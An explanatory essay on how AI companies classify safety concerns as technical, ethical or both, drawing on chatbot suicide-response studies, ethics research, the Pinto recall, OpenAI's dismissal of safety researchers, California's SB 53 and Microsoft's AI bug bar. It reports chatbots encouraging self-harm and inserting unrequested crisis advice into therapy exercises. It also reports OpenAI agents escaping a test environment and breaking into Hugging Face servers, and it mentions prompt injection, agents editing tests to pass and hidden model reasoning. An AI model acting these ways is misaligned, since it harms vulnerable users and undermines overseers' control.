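# How AI developers decide whether a safety concern is technical or ethical

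## What makes a safety concern technical, ethical or both

AI companies regularly receive reports from users, outside researchers and employees that a product may be hurting someone. Before anyone can act on a report, somebody has to decide what kind of problem it describes. Some problems need an engineer to fix something, others need a person with authority to decide whose interests or which values come first, and many need both. How the company classifies the problem largely determines who works on it and what counts as solving it. No published study has measured how often AI companies misclassify reports, so the evidence comes from their published policies, interviews, single incidents and other fields.

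### One concern, two sets of questions

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times because they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, and then changed the subject. The chatbots recommended outside help in all 2,550 conversations, nearly always in the first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The more persistent chatbots did not necessarily provide good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject, and across all the chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the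 person from seeking it.

That study used a scripted user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations and found 69 messages in which people expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The logs are older than the scripted test, so some of the gap may be due to better models.

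An engineer who receives this concern will try to reproduce it, identifying the turn at which the behaviour changes, the model version and any hidden instructions. The engineer will also need a test to show whether the behaviour has stopped. Technical repairs can reduce such failures without eliminating them. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a set of simulated conversations with adolescents, a prompt that alerted chatbots that they might be talking to a teenager cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

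An ethics reviewer would start by asking how often a chatbot should press a person who has already said no, whether it should press harder if the person is fourteen or has announced a plan for tonight, and who at the company gets to decide. Pressing more often can interfere with therapy, even when it is meant to keep people safe. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful (2026)* covers 274 flagged cases in which models inserted crisis hotlines or emergency advice into controlled therapy exercises, where a patient may need to learn that distress is survivable without outside soothing. Gemini accounted for 139 of the cases and Sonnet for two, which suggests that better training can prevent much of this harm, but someone must still decide how much of the rest to accept.

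### The basic terms

A *concern* is a report or suspicion that an AI system, or a plan for one, could cause harm. *Triage* means first deciding what kind of concern it is, how urgent it is and who handles it. *Referral* means sending a concern to people with other expertise or more authority.

*Technical handling* means treating a concern as a fault with a specifiable fix and a test that shows the fix worked. *Ethical handling* means treating it as a *value choice*, a decision between people's interests or between values that measurement alone cannot settle. Someone with authority must make and justify that decision. A *mixed concern* contains both a fault and a value choice.

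Teams can misclassify a safety concern in two ways. A team makes an *ethical-as-technical error* when it treats a concern that involves a value choice as only a fault, and so overlooks the choice or fails to make it. It makes a *technical-as-ethical error* when it treats a fault as a question of values or character and doesn't fix the cause.

The words "measurement alone" are important in the definition of a value choice because many questions look like disputes about values when nobody has collected the data. Which kinds of continued engagement lead a suicidal person to seek help is a factual question, and Nepal and colleagues point out that it remains untested. A good trial could answer it. Even with the results, someone would still have to weigh the people who got help because the chatbot kept asking against those who closed the app because it wouldn't stop.

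Some evidence suggests that experts differ over values here. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities after a shared training session. Their agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed more over replies about suicide than over replies about attention deficit disorder. In interviews, each gave a coherent reason for their scores. The first mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone, while the second worried that a safe but cold reply would drive the person away. The third wanted replies to take account of culture and to state outright that the user was talking to an AI.

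Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and another study found more agreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that three raters agreed unanimously on 74.7% of 450 ratings of simulated conversations. Those raters chose among a few broad categories, such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", while the psychiatrists used five-point scales. Both results could easily be true, because clinicians may agree that a reply is dangerous and still disagree about how forceful a good reply should be.

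### Two questions instead of one label

It is better to sort a safety concern by asking two separate questions than by asking whether it is technical or ethical. The first is whether there is a fault with a testable fix, and the second is whether there is a value choice. The answers are independent, so a concern can be technical, ethical, both or neither.

| Fault with a testable fix? | Value choice? | Example |
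|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | An automated checker demands a crisis line from chatbot replies that already contain one |
| No | Yes | A company must decide whether to contact the parents of a suicidal teenager |
| Yes | Yes | A chatbot drops the subject of outside help as soon as a suicidal user refuses it |
| No | No | A filter flags a history question about violence, and a reviewer finds no threat in it |

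The faulty checker was a language model that Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) used in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* to judge whether chatbot replies obeyed safety rules written with clinicians. Of 65 replies that already had a crisis resource, the model marked 55 as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model a plain factual question about those 55 replies, it identified a recognised resource in 54 of them. Nobody's interests depend on whether the model asks for a resource that is already there, and anyone can check whether the error has been fixed.

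In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Sam Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. If an under-18 user had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the user's parents and, failing that, would contact the authorities if harm was imminent. Altman conceded that not everyone would agree. People could still object to the policy even if the software worked exactly as designed.

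Cases in the last row can still involve ethical and technical questions. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss those that pose little risk or break no rule. A dismissal requires no new value choice only because someone already made one when writing the rule. If the filter repeatedly flags history homework, that pattern is a technical fault.

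A safety concern can be technical, ethical, both or neither, so two mutually exclusive labels can't cover every case. If the person doing triage has to choose one label for a mixed concern, the record omits whatever belonged under the other. If the suicidal user's case is filed as technical, it closes when the new test passes, even though nobody has decided how persistent the chatbot should be. If it is filed as ethical, it waits for a committee while the chatbot carries on as before. Recording separately whether a concern is technical and whether it is ethical keeps both tasks open, and each can be closed on its own evidence.

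Over about a year, OpenAI handled the technical and ethical questions about self-harm separately. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) disclosed that safeguards could weaken in long conversations and that the software that detects harmful content sometimes underestimated its severity. The same post disclosed a value choice not to report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In 2026 OpenAI reported progress on recognising risk that emerges over time, with safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improving by 39% on its default model. That improvement has no bearing on whom OpenAI should alert about a user at risk, or on what terms. OpenAI addressed that question separately in May 2026, when it let adults nominate a friend or relative whom it may alert. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that trained staff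 review each case before any alert goes out and that the contact receives no transcript.

Technical and ethical questions are distinct, but the same piece of work often involves both. OpenAI said it was adjusting its detection thresholds so that protections would trigger "when they should". A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who aren't, so an engineer who sets it is also making a value choice.

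### Gabriel on the two parts of alignment

Philosophers have argued for some time about how technical and ethical questions are entangled in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) divides the problem in two. The technical part is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values to encode, if any.

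Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later.

Gabriel's first reason concerns training methods. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This closely resembles utilitarianism, which holds that people should produce the greatest total happiness. It is harder to reconcile with the view that people need only *enough* of certain goods, and harder still with rights, which forbid doing certain things to a person however large the benefit to others. Kantian and contractualist theories require even more, because an agent must understand what a reason is and test it. Gabriel therefore suggests that the choice of method may narrow the range of values a developer can build in. Part of his argument is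 now dated, because he was writing about agents that mostly could not handle reasons at all, whereas current chatbots discuss them fluently. However, fluent discussion doesn't guarantee that a system will respect anyone's rights.

The second reason has held up better. Some researchers hoped to avoid writing down moral principles by having systems learn from human examples. Gabriel replies that choosing the examples raises the normative question again, because someone must decide whose examples to use, whether to include people who behave badly, and who counts as a moral expert if the system is to imitate one. People can be mistaken about what they ought to do, so no amount of data about what they do or believe can settle the matter by itself.

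When one of the psychiatrists scored a reply 4 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear, another scored it 2 in 96% of cases. Training a model on the average pushes it towards a 3. Jafari and colleagues observe that this standard reflects neither expert's judgement. A developer who averages the scores as a routine step in preparing data is therefore also deciding what a chatbot should tell a suicidal person about itself.

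### The case against separating them at all

Software engineers try to work on one aspect of a program at a time and to keep the parts that handle different aspects apart, a principle called separation of concerns. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics cannot be one of these separate parts. The paper is about coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. An agent that adds a feature also determines how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal details end up in the logs, and whether a blind person can use the new screen with a screen reader. All of these look like implementation details, and a developer may approve the agent's change without anyone having made the choices deliberately. The paper connects this with *ethical fading*, a psychology term for people losing sight of the moral side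 of a decision.

Their paper is a review. They searched PhilPapers, an index of academic philosophy, for work on the ethics of AI agents published since 2023, kept 33 peer-reviewed papers and sorted the passages that dealt with ethics into eight themes. From these they derive five recommendations for teams that use coding agents:

- Decide which kinds of choice an agent must refer to a human, and have it list every choice that its task left open.
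- Keep the changes that agents submit small enough for one person to read.
- Back up written instructions to agents with automatic checks, because an instruction records what a team wants and doesn't enforce it.
- Watch for changes to the tests, since an agent that can edit a test can also make it pass.
- Record which agent and configuration produced each change, and who approved it.

The recommendations seem sensible, but they rest on philosophical arguments about AI agents in general. No software team has tried them as a set, and the paper presents them as options. Its argument that ethical and technical concerns are inseparable is also uneven. The paper notes that four of its seven research questions draw on more than one theme. But all the themes are ethical, so this mainly shows that ethical topics overlap with each other, not with engineering. The examples of logs and screen readers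 are much stronger evidence.

Lyu and colleagues' mental-health checker is a better example. When the software could not establish a fact, such as whether a user was in crisis, they had it assume the more cautious answer. They say this began as an implementation default, with no recorded clinical rationale beyond caution. After they revised the rules and the prompt, the share of replies the system blocked rose from 6% to 16% in a test on 500 borderline health questions, each judged harmless by at least four of seven other safety filters. The team traced the rise largely to cases where the model's answers did not fit the required format and the system used the cautious default instead. They then presented the increase in blocked replies to the two clinicians on the project, both doctoral trainees, who chose to keep the default.

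The code contained a value choice that engineers had made without quite meaning to. But the story also counts against the strongest reading of Cheong and colleagues, because once the team had measured the downside, it could take the choice out of the code and give it to people better placed to make it. Cheong and colleagues' first recommendation depends on the same separation, since a team can't tell an agent which choices to refer to a human without first distinguishing those choices from the rest. Their argument rules out an ethics department that looks at finished software, but developers can still ask two questions about every concern.

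A concern also needs someone responsible for it, because one that belongs to everyone is likely to be delayed. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that even an imperfect distinction between the neighbouring fields of AI safety and AI ethics helps people agree on which methods to use and who is responsible for what, both before and after something goes wrong. They add that grouping safety with other good qualities makes it harder to see when one comes at the expense of another.

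### How "safety" came to cover both

The word "safety" is little help in deciding whether a concern is technical or ethical. Fearnley and Habli argue that it has undergone *concept creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how concepts of harm expand over time. They start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

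The word "safety" has since broadened to cover new kinds of harm and milder ones. Government and research bodies now count biased hiring software and damage to democracy as AI safety concerns, and others use the term for the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity. Safety science traditionally counted death, injury and severe psychological damage, but researchers now also count low mood and emotional dependence on a chatbot. The suicidal user falls within the old meaning because the harm is death, while a lonely user who comes to rely on the chatbot's company falls only within the new one.

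Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether this change is for better or worse. A wider concept of safety encourages developers to look for harms they used to miss and to specify which ones they mean. It also causes disputes. After the first international AI safety summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli base their argument on definitions and selected documents and do not count how people use the word "safety", so it shows the direction of the change better than its size.

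Safety may also never have been as narrow as the baseline suggests. In *A shrinking path to safety* (Edinburgh Futures Institute, 2023), Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger recall that engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic. Each device had a fault that engineers could measure and repair, but its design also reflected a decision about whose bodies to test on. Leaving people out in this way is an example of what researchers call an abstraction trap. Even the definition from safety science contains the word "unacceptable", and Fearnley and Habli agree that deciding what is acceptable requires a value judgement. Safety already involved value choices before the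 creep, which has made them more numerous and easier to see.

As a result, people triaging reports can no longer tell from the word "safety" who should receive them. Security response teams usually handle security vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone gain data, access or control they should not have, while product engineering teams handle other malfunctions. Bug bounty rules, which set the terms on which companies pay outsiders for reports, also treat security vulnerabilities as a separate category. Policy teams decide what a model may say and do, legal teams deal with possible breaches of the law, and responsible AI teams examine how a system affects the people who use it or live with its decisions.

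## How people on a team notice, describe and raise a concern

These teams can act on a concern only after someone notices it, puts it into words, decides that it is their business and tells someone else. Concerns can disappear at any of these steps, usually without leaving a record. Researchers therefore study this stage through laboratory experiments and what people remember, and much of their work covers software in general or predates today's AI.

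### Why people miss the ethical side of a decision

Cheong and colleagues used ethical fading to explain how developers fail to notice the choices that coding agents make. The idea comes from the psychologists Tenbrunsel and Messick, who argued in *Ethical Fading* (2004) that people often act badly because they have deceived themselves about what kind of decision they face. Euphemisms help people deceive themselves by making a harm sound like something else. So does a series of small steps, each only slightly worse than the last. People also misjudge what caused a harm and see events mainly from their own side. Tenbrunsel and Messick thought ethics training would achieve little if it ignored these habits.

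People can use euphemisms without meaning to mislead anyone. "Session continues after declined referral" would accurately describe what happened in the chatbot tests when the suicidal user refused outside help, but it doesn't mention the person.

*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) describes how ethical fading works over time. Before a decision, people predict that they will follow their principles. When they decide, they ask what makes sense right now, and their other goals keep them from considering the ethical question at all. Afterwards they remember behaving better than they did. If that is right, a team will struggle to learn from a concern it missed, because its members will sincerely remember taking it seriously.

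Tenbrunsel and Messick published the best-known evidence in 1999. In their experiments, participants decided whether to keep to an agreement to cut harmful emissions. Some faced a modest fine for breaking it, and others faced no penalty. Those who faced the fine cheated more, even though it should have encouraged them to comply. In an essay carried by Almendron, *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior*, Tenbrunsel and Max Bazerman explain that participants saw an ethical dilemma when there was no penalty and a financial decision when there was one.

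Nobody has repeated this experiment with AI developers, but an internal form could plausibly have the same effect as the fine if its only question about a possible harm is how much a delay would cost.

Other experiments also suggest this. People shared less generously in a game labelled "Wall Street" than in one labelled "community", although the payoffs were identical. In another study, negotiators who stood to lose money lied more than those who stood to gain, but only under time pressure, which is common before a product launch. Rees and colleagues reinterpret these older results, offering fading as a possible explanation for behaviour that others had attributed to greed. The behaviour is well documented, but it is much harder to establish whether the participants failed to see the ethical issue or saw it and didn't care enough.

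### The Pinto recall case

Dennis Gioia described the problem from his own experience in a 1992 essay, *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*. He coordinated vehicle recalls at Ford from 1973 to 1975 and later became a management professor. Reports of defects and accidents arrived constantly, and part of his job was to pick out the few that might justify a recall. He looked for frequent failures that he could trace to a particular component.

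The Ford Pinto was a small car that could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind, even at low speed. The early reports were few and did not point to a broken part, so they did not stand out. Gioia saw the remains of a burnt Pinto and was disturbed enough to raise it with his colleagues. They voted against recommending a recall, and he voted with them. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978.

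Gioia wrote that before he joined Ford, he would have said the company had an ethical obligation to recall the car, and he taught students the same thing after he left. But he didn't recall the case having strong ethical overtones while he worked there. He blamed *scripts*, mental routines for handling familiar kinds of cases without thinking each one through, and the script for recalls had no step for ethics.

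One man wrote this account from memory long after the events, and he had a personal interest in how readers judged them. It is persuasive mainly because the routine it describes was sensible. A recall office should look for frequent failures with traceable causes, and this method usually works, but it works badly for rare, severe harms that result from a design. A chatbot that stops suggesting help after a user declines once may pose the same problem, because few users get that far and no component has broken.

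### Putting the concern into words

The words someone uses to describe a problem affect which fixes people will consider. The most detailed evidence comes from *It's about power*, in which Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on or might have worked on. The survey ran for 87 days in 2022 and drew 115 responses, and 21 of the respondents also gave interviews. They had been coding for an average of 17 years. Because they volunteered, the study cannot show how common any concern is.

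The researchers deliberately left "ethical" undefined, and the answers varied widely. Military uses came up most often, mentioned by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). People also differed in how much of their employer's business they questioned.

| What the concern was about | Example from Widder and colleagues | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A simulation used in crane safety gave wrong results | The firm investigated at once and found a data-entry error |
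| A feature | Insurance software rounded the location of properties, which could deny some people cover | The client rejected a fix and the engineer resigned |
| A whole product | An engineer suspected that telecoms software served government surveillance | The engineer felt powerless and worked less |
| The organisation's purpose | An engineer prevented fraud at a payday lender but objected to payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

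Changes to code worked best for bugs and features. They couldn't help the man at the payday lender, whose fraud software may have been excellent. Microsoft's employees have faced a similar problem, because fixing a bug doesn't answer a concern about who the customer is. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, employees were among the people who contacted the company after reports alleged that Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the conflict in Gaza.

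The insurance case involved both a technical and an ethical concern. The software gave a yes or no answer on whether a property was eligible, and rounding the property's coordinates could put it on the wrong side of a boundary. The engineer suggested a third answer, "maybe", which would prompt a closer check. He had once lost belongings in a flood and was thinking about people who would have no cover. The client told him she didn't care and he just needed to do it, and his manager threatened to fire him. His technical fix was reasonable, but nobody with authority accepted that there was an ethical problem to fix.

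Engineers who expect that reaction may leave the ethics out. One machine-learning researcher worried that a project to identify faces would enable surveillance. He told managers that the team had too few people for identification and proposed verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. The managers agreed. In effect, he had deliberately caused an ethical-as-technical error, which was clever and probably his only way to get a better outcome. But the company changed course without deciding anything about surveillance, so a manager who later hired more people would have no recorded reason not to return to identification.

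### Deciding whether it is one's job

People may also keep quiet because they think a problem lies outside their work. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) found in *Power and Play* that the idea of "scope", which in software projects means what a piece of work includes, also limits what people feel able to say about ethics. They studied a team's "license to critique", meaning how free its members feel to raise concerns that the official guidelines don't mention.

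Researchers recruited 16 people from three company teams and one activist group. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game that pairs a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user. The researchers then interviewed nearly all the players about how the game differed from their normal discussions. The game broadened the conversation, but the researchers thought it unlikely to change any product, because talking about an imaginary robot is much safer than questioning one the company is about to sell. The game seemed more useful for finding out which colleagues shared a player's worries. All four teams had discussed AI ethics before, so teams that never do may well feel less free to raise concerns.

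Guidelines can also narrow the range of concerns a team considers. *Power and Play* cites a satirical paper in which a system meets the usual standards of fairness, accountability and transparency while turning elderly people into "high-nutrient slurry". But an earlier study of fairness checklists found that some workers feared getting a reputation as troublemakers, and that a checklist could protect them when they raised concerns. A checklist could plausibly make the concerns it lists easier to raise and other concerns easier to dismiss.

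Even people whose job is ethics have trouble getting concerns onto the agenda. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers. They found that product launches took priority, that ethical work was hard to express in the metrics companies reward, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships this work depended on. Individuals who raised concerns therefore took personal risks, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

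A more recent survey complicates that last finding. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners in two rounds, in August 2024 and January 2025. Women, disabled people and people of colour reported ethical concerns more often and also felt more able to act on them. Practitioners overall often lacked the support they needed.

The two studies measured different things, and a person can feel able to speak up while facing a greater risk for doing so. The sample also makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from race, gender or where people live and work, because white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones each made up about 28% of it. The survey does support the modest conclusion that who is on a team affects which concerns the team hears about.

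Olson and colleagues also gave respondents a list of ethical issues, based partly on complaints in app reviews, whereas Widder and colleagues let people define the term themselves. A list makes answers easier to compare, but it may steer people towards the issues app users complain about, which are unlikely to include drone navigation.

### What speaking up costs

Many of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed felt they had little power, even though they were experienced and their skills were in high demand. Money was the most obvious reason. Some had families to support, and one interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and cannot quickly find another. When another interviewee raised a concern, a director told them their career in the aid sector was pretty much over.

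Hostile managers discouraged people from raising concerns, but some respondents also found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. One man said that working remotely helped because he cared less what his manager thought. Savings, seniority and good access to executives also made it easier to act. One company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use, so employees could refuse without first having to persuade anyone.

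Refusing to do the work sometimes succeeded. An engineer on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients and told a manager he would not make it, even if he was written up or fired. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Several others did their work badly on purpose, which may have slowed projects they disliked but gave their employers no chance to understand the objection.

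### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They had been pressing the company to keep its models *monitorable*, meaning that people can read and check the models' written reasoning. They had also raised concerns about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand.

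In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact. METR hired an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to help read the logs.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, a news site published details of a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made the model's thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. The company fired the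 three researchers a week later.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called this a "breach of trust" and said the decision to fire them was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, although this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI is not the only developer that wants to protect its model designs. When Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to its own employees' that month, it told employees not to share model architectures with them.

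The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.

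Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, that it had not done so, and that she reported the matter herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI replied that the access itself was not the problem. If Wang is right, the company judged her character over a permission it should have fixed, which would be a technical-as-ethical error.

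OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot settle who is right. The researchers saw messages to Greenblatt as part of investigating a safety failure, while OpenAI's security staff, who ran the inquiry, saw them as a possible leak. A written rule on what employees may tell outside evaluators, and through which apps, would have made surprises less likely on both sides. The researchers asked for such a rule in a letter to the company's leadership, and thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI told staff it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Even a justified dismissal could have that effect if nobody explains it.

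### Leaving in order to be heard

Many of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study who resigned found it bittersweet, since their employer could replace them. Researchers who resign from prominent AI companies can also make their reasons public, because newspapers will print them.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic criticising how the company handles safety problems in general. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* says he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson wanted the layers of redundancy and slow planning that nuclear plants and airports use. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never knowingly met a colleague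 with experience of keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe. A company without such people may also lack anyone who would recognise the kind of warning that reactor operators learn to take seriously.

OpenAI responded that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Its staff disagreed publicly about the criticism. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", and another employee, who called iterative deployment a massive success.

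Robinson also told an interviewer that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem, because nobody yet knows how to solve it. This makes some alignment failures hard to triage, since handling them as technical problems requires a fix and a test that nobody can yet specify. The company must still decide whether to release the model while the research continues, and that is a value choice even if everyone involved considers the problem purely technical.

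Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over the adverts it had started putting in ChatGPT, a matter closer to a pure value choice. OpenAI promised to label the adverts and to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, and engineers can test both promises. But Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig expected the company to abandon these promises eventually, because it was building a business that would give it reasons to. Tests showing that OpenAI was keeping its promises at the time would not have addressed that concern.

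### What California law protects

Employees need a way to raise a concern without resigning first, and California's SB 53 gives some of them one. As passed by the California Legislature, the law forbids the developers it covers to punish or silence certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, to their managers or to colleagues with the power to investigate or correct it. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (Mayer Brown, 2025).

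Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update anyone who made a qualifying report on its investigation and any action it has taken. These updates address a common failing, in which a company accepts a report and then says nothing more about it. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

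The law is also more favourable to employees who sue. They need to show that a protected report probably contributed to their punishment. The employer must then prove, to a stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report.

However, the protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger they report must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve particular kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Employees can also report that the company has broken SB 53's safety and transparency provisions, which forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

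A customer-support worker who reads that a chatbot stopped mentioning help to a suicidal teenager probably doesn't hold a job that qualifies for SB 53's reporting channel, and the harm is too small and of the wrong kind. Other laws may protect the report, but SB 53's channel doesn't have to accept it. How an employee first describes a concern also matters. A report that a model "behaves oddly" when its inputs suggest nobody is watching may not qualify, but the employee has a much better claim if they can explain how that behaviour might let the model escape control.

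The law's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Employees who take a concern to one must rely on their employer's rules or on other laws for protection. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The annual report will not count concerns that employees raised only inside their companies.

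## How companies sort reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers risk less than employees when they criticise an AI product, because the developer doesn't pay their wages. They usually deal with the developer through published rules, which list the kinds of problem the company wants to hear about and the kinds it will pay for. These rules are the most visible form of triage at AI companies. They show how a company intends to sort reports, but its staff may sort them differently in practice.

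### Why a bounty needs a definition of a bug

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find faults in a company's products and report them privately. Under *coordinated disclosure*, researchers agree to give the company reasonable time to fix a fault, after which they are free to publish it. The motto "we buy bugs, not silence" appears in Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

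Companies that pay for bug reports have to define what counts as a bug. A company that promised to pay for anything wrong with its chatbot would owe money to anyone who had received a bad answer. Researchers also want to know in advance whether weeks of work could earn them anything. Google, for example, pays only the first person to report a bug, so its staff must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same one.

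Security specialists already had a definition of a vulnerability that worked for ordinary software. It is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means reading or changing what they shouldn't, or stopping the system from working. This definition clearly covers a chatbot that leaks a stranger's emails, but not one that gives a suicidal user bad advice, because nobody has broken into anything.

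### Microsoft's two tracks

Microsoft publishes a "bug bar" for AI, a set of tables that its security response centre uses to sort reports and decide how serious they are. In the version current in June 2026, staff first separate security vulnerabilities from content-related issues, which are reports about what a model's output contains.

Staff rate the severity of a security vulnerability mainly by what an attacker could achieve, but also by how easy the attack is. In prompt injection, for example, a model wrongly obeys instructions in text from an untrusted source. Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. It rates the injection Important if the user must first click on something.

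Other attacks extract information from the model itself, and Microsoft rates these by how confidential the information is. It rates stealing a confidential model as Critical, reconstructing individual records from confidential training data as Important, and working out only whether a particular record was in the data as Moderate. These reports count only if the attacker can be confident enough of the result. Microsoft does not accept extracting a service's system prompt (the hidden instructions its developer gives the model) as a vulnerability.

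Microsoft handles content-related issues separately and lists eleven categories of them, including self-harm, hate speech, election integrity, inappropriate language and fairness, which covers biased outcomes and worse service for particular groups. Staff decide only whether a report is in scope for investigation and do not assign it a severity "at this stage". They consider how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was easy to find elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. They concentrate on finished services rather than experimental ones, leaving earlier problems to Microsoft's reviews before release. The security centre cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to other channels.

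The two tracks can produce odd results. A researcher who works out what proportion of a confidential training set belongs to a sensitive group has found a vulnerability rated Moderate, but showing that the finished model treats members of that group worse counts as a content-related issue and gets no severity rating.

Microsoft has a defensible reason to be cautious about rating content reports. Security staff have decades of practice in rating data leaks, whereas rating an unfair answer requires a value choice about how much unfairness matters. But staff still have to make that choice when they decide which content report to investigate first, and without ratings, outsiders can't see how they make it. The published classification lists both encouraging suicide and using profanity, but doesn't rank one above the other.

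Microsoft also attributes content that diverges from its principles to malfunctions or malicious use, so it is unclear how it would classify such content from a system working as designed. The self-harm category covers content that "promotes, glorifies, or encourages" self-harm, so a report of a chatbot that merely stops mentioning help after a suicidal user declines it may not qualify. Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive and that it welcomes reports about safety and societal harm, so its staff could still accept such a report.

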